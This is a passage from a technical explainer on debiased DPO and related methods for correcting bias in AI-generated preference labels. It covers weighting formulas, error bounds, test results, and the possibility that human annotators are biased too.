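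If the student could learn only about length, minimising this loss would make it prefer the longer answer 57% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.28. With the AI labels alone, the bonus would be 0.85. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers are long. At λ = 5, that share would rise to 51% with the correction and 95% without it. Strong optimisation also magnifies the remaining uncertainty. If the 57% were off by 1.7 points either way, the corrected share could be anywhere from 42% to 59%.

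The weight w allows for human-labelled pairs that come from a different model:

w = [π_AI(y₁ | x) / π_H(y₁ | x)] · [π_AI(y₂ | x) / π_H(y₂ | x)]

Here π_AI is the model that wrote the answers in the AI-labelled set, and π_H is the model that wrote those in the human-labelled set. Pairs typical of the AI-labelled set get more weight. These ratios can become extreme because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. If each token of two 200-token answers is 1% more likely under π_AI, the weight is 54. The formula also doesn't correct for differences in the prompts. A developer can avoid both problems by drawing the pairs for human labelling at random from the AI-labelled set, which makes every weight 1.

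Xia and colleagues prove that the student's shortfall in reward, compared with the ideal student, is at most of the order of

(1/(βε)) · [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖]

where v measures the complexity of the student, ν is the rate of disagreement between the AI and people, ‖ŵ − w‖ is the error in the estimated weights, and ε is a lower limit on the weights and the starting model's probabilities. As in the example, human labels go further when disagreement is rare.

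The loss has a weakness that the theorem's assumptions rule out. On a pair where the labels disagree, the correction term pushes the student towards the human choice equally hard no matter how strongly the student already prefers it, whereas the push from ordinary DPO fades. A flexible student could therefore keep lowering the loss by memorising a few hundred pairs.

### What the tests of debiased DPO show

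In their main tests, Xia and colleagues started with correct labels, reversed 40% of them at random to imitate AI labels, and restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. In a fourth test, Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels and the much larger Qwen3-30B stood in for human labellers. The table gives the students' win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

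| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue with Qwen3-1.7B labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Debiased DPO closed most of the gap in the tests with random reversals. But these reversals add noise to the labels rather than bias, so ordinary DPO may have done badly mainly because its training signal was weak.

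The test with Qwen3-1.7B is more relevant because a real labeller can make systematic errors. In that test, the correction closed about 60% of the gap. However, Qwen3-30B both supplied the "human" labels and judged the students, so the test shows that the method moved the students towards that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

None of the tests included a student trained only on the human labels. This comparison matters because the AI and the reference labels disagreed on about 40% of pairs, and in the length example the correction stopped helping at a rate well below that. Training a student is more complicated than estimating one percentage, so the AI labels may still have helped. But the tests only show that correcting the AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected.

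Xia and colleagues also propose debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It maximises the probability that people prefer the student's answer to the starting model's, minus the usual KL penalty. The labeller estimates this probability from fresh answers during training, and the method subtracts the labeller's weighted average error on the human-labelled pairs. The error bound multiplies the labeller's error by the error in estimating the source of the human-labelled answers, so one can be large if the other is small.

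DIPO takes more computation because the student must write new answers, and the labeller must judge them, throughout training. Its results were also weaker. In a summarization test with Qwen3-30B as the labeller and gpt-oss-20b in place of people, it raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0% when the student wrote with little randomness, and from 65.5% to 67.8% with more randomness. A simpler method without bias correction reached 76.7% and 74.6% in the same two settings. The proof that DIPO is more precise than human labels alone assumes that the AI's preferences approach the human ones as the data grow, which a persistent bias would prevent.

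### What the developer has to know in advance

Retraining on counterfactual pairs, reward shaping and the agreement penalty work only on biases that someone has already identified. They wouldn't have prevented the spread of "goblin" in ChatGPT unless OpenAI had suspected that word beforehand. Retraining also requires human judgements on controlled pairs, because it aims to match how much people prefer a feature, and they may have some preference for it.

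Debiased DPO can correct a bias that nobody has identified, but only if the bias appears often enough in the doubly labelled sample. If a trait distinguishes the answers in 1% of pairs, a random sample of 500 contains about five such pairs. An estimate of people's preference for the trait from five human labels would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful. If the developer already suspects a rare trait, collecting human labels for 100 pairs chosen to contain it would reduce the standard error to five points.

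The developer can therefore combine the methods, using a random sample to find common errors and then building controlled pairs to measure and correct them. But after changing the labeller, the developer has to measure the new labeller's errors, because the old sample compares human labels with the old labeller's verdicts.

### When the human labels are biased too

All corrections that rely on human labels treat those labels as the truth. Debiased DPO removes the difference between the labeller and the people who judged the sample, so any bias these people have remains. If the labeller makes the same mistake as these people, the two labels agree and the correction is zero.

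One possible source of human bias is the conditions under which annotators work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing work could change which answers people prefer. They write the probability that enters the labels as an average over the annotators' states:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = average over states s of σ(r(x, y₁ | s) − r(x, y₂ | s))

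Suppose rested annotators choose the longer answer 50% of the time and tired ones 60%, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough at a glance. If half the labels come from tired annotators, the human labels will favour the longer answer 55% of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the 55% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 50%.

Shared conditions also make the labels less independent. If the errors in 500 labels had an average correlation of only 0.01, the labels would be as informative as about 83 independent ones. The standard error of the human estimate would then be 5.4 points, not the 2.2 given by the usual formula, which is valid only for independent errors.

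So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test it but report no measured effect on preference labels. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less comes from comparing ordinary answers. The evidence for other human biases is stronger. For example, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies in Anthropic's early training data.

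These biases are a reason to choose the human reference carefully, but not to prefer uncorrected AI labels, which can be even more biased. When an answer can be checked, annotators should have the time and tools to check it, which made the largest difference in the Skywork experiments. When people disagree about values, the developer has to decide whose labels to use as the reference. Country-specific methods such as SCPO make this choice explicit.

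Debiased DPO has a further problem when annotators use language models. An annotator who consults a model that shares the labeller's bias will agree with the labeller more often, so the measured error shrinks although the labeller is no better. A developer can check for this by having a second group judge a random part of the sample without a model. If the unaided group chooses the longer answer 50% of the time and the aided group 55%, the aided labels would leave up to five percentage points of the labeller's bias uncorrected.
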